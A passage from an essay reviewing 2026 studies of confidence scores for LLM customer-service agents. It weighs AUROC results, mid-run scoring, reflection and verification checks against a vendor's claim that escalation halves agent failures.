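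### What an AUROC figure means for escalation

Most of these studies report AUROC, which for agents is the chance that a successful run has a higher score than a failed one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and below that, failed runs tend to score higher than successful ones.

AUROC measures how well scores rank successes above failures, so it can't be compared directly with Cleanlab's "up to 50%" cut in failures, but a rough conversion is possible. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 cases, and its operator wants to halve the failure rate among the cases the agent keeps by escalating those with the lowest scores. Suppose also that the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

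| AUROC | Cases to escalate | Cases the agent still solves | Failure rate among cases it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 21 | 71 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 58 | 38 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 96 | 4 | 10% |

Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, so these numbers are only a guide. But all three operators could truthfully report a 50% cut, even though the one with an AUROC of 0.60 would have an agent that did almost no work.

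### Scores for whole runs on Tau²-Bench

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested five language models on all three Tau²-Bench domains and on 200 tool-use tasks from the BFCL-v4 benchmark. They let each agent finish, scored the run in several ways and compared those scores with the benchmark's grade. They did not use the scores to stop or correct the agents.

In one set of tests, the model read the transcript up to its last action and judged whether it had succeeded. The best AUROC was 0.85 in telecom, 0.71 in retail and 0.70 in airline. Each figure is the highest of ten results, from five models each asked in two ways. Other airline results were below chance. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored only 0.23 on one of the two measures, but that figure is imprecise because the model solved just ten of the 50 cases.

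Two other tests come closer to what TLM does. TLM's consistency check keeps the transcript fixed and has the verifier write the next step several times. Bouchard and Chauhan tried something similar with GPT-4o mini on the airline cases, and AUROC reached at most 0.588. They also reran the whole conversation three times and compared the runs, which an operator can't do with a real customer. The best AUROC from that test was 0.65 for the same model and 0.87 for another.

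The other test concerns Cleanlab's escalation rule. The software escalates a case at the first score below the threshold, which amounts to judging the case by its lowest score. Bouchard and Chauhan applied a lowest-score rule to token probabilities. For GPT-4o mini, the rule gave an AUROC of 0.72 in retail and 0.24 in telecom. An operator who withheld the telecom runs with the lowest scores would have had a lower success rate on the remaining runs than one who withheld runs at random.

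Run length may be part of the reason, since a long run has more chances to include one very low score. GPT-4o mini solved only 11% of the telecom cases, and if it tended to fail by giving up early, its successful runs would have been the long ones. TLM's scores might not behave this way, because they combine consistency with self-reflection. Still, testing a lowest-score rule on retail cases would not have shown a company how the rule would perform in telecom.

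*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC figures from 0.47 to 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the open model Kimi-K2.5 on the retail and telecom cases. The best figure came from GPT-4.1's stated confidence in telecom. These results are weaker evidence against Cleanlab's method because Oh and colleagues averaged the scores over each run. If 19 steps score 0.9 and one disastrous step scores 0.1, the average is still 0.86. Kimi-K2.5's telecom figures also rest on very few failures, since it solved 96.5% of those cases.

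Errors in the benchmark make every score look worse than it is. If an agent follows the policy and the answer key is wrong, a high score counts as a mistake. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using 26 airline cases without known faults. The Princeton team had each agent rate its own confidence after finishing. For nearly all the agents, confidence was a better guide to performance on these cases than on the full set of 50, mainly because it was better calibrated. But AUROC was still low, ranging from 0.42 to 0.75, according to Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. The study included models as strong as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, so weak models and faulty answer keys can't fully explain the low figures.

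TLM may do better than self-assessment alone. In Chen and Mueller's original tests on short questions, combining self-reflection with consistency worked much better than using either one. But Huang and Mueller's text gives no AUROC for TLM's scores on Tau²-Bench, so it's unclear which row of the table above is closest to their agents.

### Scores taken halfway through a run

A score given at the end of a run comes too late to stop an agent from issuing a wrong refund, so Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, measured how early a score begins to predict failure. They gave five open models hard research questions, tools for searching and reading the web, and up to 80 tool calls per question. The agents stated their confidence at every step, and the researchers also computed four measures from token probabilities.

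At the end of a run, the agent's stated confidence reached an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the five signals exceeded 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. An alarm that flagged every run with stated confidence below 80% would have added little at the halfway point, when 68% of flagged runs went on to fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, 95% of flagged runs were failures, but the alarm would have missed more than half of all failures.

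Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call path switching. An agent follows one line of search, gives up and tries another, so its early uncertainty may concern a path unrelated to its final answer. On BrowseComp, one of their three sets of questions, they detected a switch in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. On the hardest BrowseComp questions, AUROC for one model rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it. That fits their explanation, but steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

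In the main experiment, agents rated how likely each step was to find useful information. This may have been the wrong question, because a useful search can still precede a wrong answer. Li and colleagues also tried two versions that asked about the final answer, using one of the models on two of the question sets, and early scores were weak in those too.

They then compared two ways of acting on low confidence. In one, the agent stopped to reflect in the middle of a run. In the other, a version of a method called BrowseConf, the agent finished its run, and if its final confidence was below 90%, the software restarted the task and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more accurate answers with both models and on all three question sets.

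Their results on another kind of task are more encouraging for Cleanlab. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands, the confidence agents stated halfway through a run had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Commands can create or change files, so early mistakes limit what the agent can do later. Agents also changed direction less often, about twice per run on average.

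Customer service resembles both kinds of task. A refund or a cancelled booking has lasting effects, like a command that deletes a file. But Cuadron and colleagues found that more than four-fifths of an agent's steps in airline and retail cases change no records. An agent that looks up the wrong order can often look up the right one next, much as a web agent can drop a bad search. A score just before a refund is therefore probably more informative than a score on an early look-up. Cleanlab's procedure escalates a case at the first low score, whichever kind of step it comes from.

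Restarting is also less practical in customer service. The software could discard an answer to a research question without anyone noticing, but it can't take back a message the customer has read, and it may not be able to undo a refund. A company that wants to prevent such mistakes has to act during the run, even if the scores are less reliable then.

A separate verifier might help. Li and colleagues had a newer model monitor another model's BrowseComp runs for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the newer model's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. Cleanlab also allows a second model to do the scoring, but TLM scores the trustworthiness of the latest output, while Li's method looked for patterns across the whole run so far.

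### Local mistakes and final outcomes

Mueller could reply that a trust score only needs to catch bad steps, not predict how a case will end. If a customer asks about her boots and the agent is about to cancel her coat order, the software should stop the cancellation whatever happens later. All the AUROC figures above measure how well scores predict the outcomes of whole runs. A score that caught every bad step could still have a low AUROC if agents usually repaired their mistakes, or if most failures had some other cause.

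This is a good defence of message revision but a weaker one of escalation. If the agent would have recovered anyway, an unnecessary rewrite takes a few seconds and some computation, whereas an unnecessary escalation means the company has paid a person to handle a case that the agent would have solved.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that well-calibrated scores for individual steps do not necessarily combine into a calibrated score for the whole run. In an invented example, an agent takes ten steps per run, and each step has a 90% chance of being right and a score of 0.9. If the errors are independent, about 35% of runs have no errors. If all the errors fall in the same tenth of runs, 90% have none. If every run has exactly one error, no run is free of errors. The step scores are correct in all three situations, so they reveal little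 about whole runs. In their own experiments, Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

To test Mueller's likely reply, researchers would need to know which individual steps were wrong. But Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found only four that grade every turn. Grading turns is also difficult in principle, because an agent often has several reasonable next steps.

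### Reflection when confidence is low

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, from Salesforce (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), describes the method most similar to Cleanlab's message revision. The agent states its confidence in each action and explains its doubts. If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent writes three new candidates that address those doubts, and the software chooses one by combining the agent's confidence in each with how much the candidates agree. The doubts also stay in the agent's transcript, where they can make later steps more cautious.

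The method raised success from 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In relative terms, the failure rate fell by 29% on ALFWorld and 19% on WebShop. These figures count every task, with no human taking over the difficult ones, so they measure something different from a failure rate after escalation. The tasks and the starting failure rates also differ from Cleanlab's.

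Zhang and colleagues included comparisons that Huang and Mueller's text lacks. An agent that reflected, but didn't use confidence to decide when to reflect, scored 66.4% on ALFWorld and 33.4% on WebShop. An agent that sampled several answers and took the most common one scored 69.5% and 37.1%. Plain sampling achieved more than half of the full method's improvement on both benchmarks. This makes it more plausible that some of the benefit of Cleanlab's message revision comes from giving the agent another try.

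Reflection can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues write that their method corrected 14.3% of the basic agent's failures and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. These are probably percentages of all tasks, because the difference between them equals the 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld. If so, the method corrected about 39% of the failures and spoiled about 6% of the successes. Reflection also tended to raise the agent's confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. A rule that accepts a rewrite because it scores higher could have the same problem, though Cleanlab reduces the risk when it uses a different model for scoring.

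### Extra checks before records change

Another approach is to ignore confidence and check the steps that can do damage. Cuadron and colleagues built SABER, a safeguard in which a second model describes each planned change to a record in plain language before the customer confirms it. SABER also repeats the relevant rules to the agent at that point and trims old material from the conversation so that the agent doesn't act on outdated information. On average, the customer has to confirm something about once every six turns.

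SABER raised the success rate of the open model Qwen3-Thinking by 28% in relative terms on airline cases and by 11% on retail cases. For Claude, the gains were 9% and 7%. These gains can't be compared directly with cuts in failures, because the relation between the two depends on the starting success rate. Going from 50% to 64% is a 28% gain in success and a 28% cut in failures, but going from 80% to 87% is a 9% gain in success and a 35% cut in failures. SABER also relies on the customer to catch mistakes, and a language model played the customer in these tests. A real customer may agree without reading the message, or lose patience with the questions.

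Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, used extra checks even more selectively. Their software sends a conversation to a stricter workflow only when it finds a conflict, such as when a customer wants an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund otherwise. In that workflow, a verifier checks each planned change to the company's records. On Tau²-Bench retail cases with such conflicts, the method improved results in all three set-ups they tried, but results over all cases were more mixed. Their main gains therefore apply to selected cases, whereas Cleanlab tested its method on whole domains. Their results do suggest that extra checks help most when a request is complicated, and that scoring every step of a simple return may waste money.

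Passing a case to a human doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports on a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When staff stepped in on their own initiative, they could resolve the problem and partly repair the customer's mood. When they took over only after software had detected frustration or scepticism, they were much less effective at restoring service quality. A trust score could help by flagging a mistake before the customer becomes annoyed. But Cleanlab's failure rate leaves out escalated cases, so it doesn't measure whether those customers got what they needed.

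### Consistency over repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability in 14 models but did not propose a way to improve it. They ran each task five times and also tested how agents handled reworded requests, failing tools and changes in data formats. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is highest when an agent either always solves a given task or always fails it. It was low across all the models, even with randomness set to zero where possible.

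Consistency matters when a company decides which cases to give an agent. If the agent fails one case in five and always fails on the same kind, the company can send those cases to people from the start, without a trust score. If the failures are scattered, the company needs a way to detect them as they happen. On the corrected airline cases, Princeton University lists one agent with 83% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.77, and another with 79% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.50. A company using the second agent would have more use for a good trust score.

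An agent can be consistent by failing at the same things every time. An agent that solved 32% of the airline cases had an outcome consistency of 0.69, well above that of the agent with 79% accuracy. Higher consistency therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures. Cleanlab's 50% figure also doesn't show whether an agent would handle the same case correctly twice.
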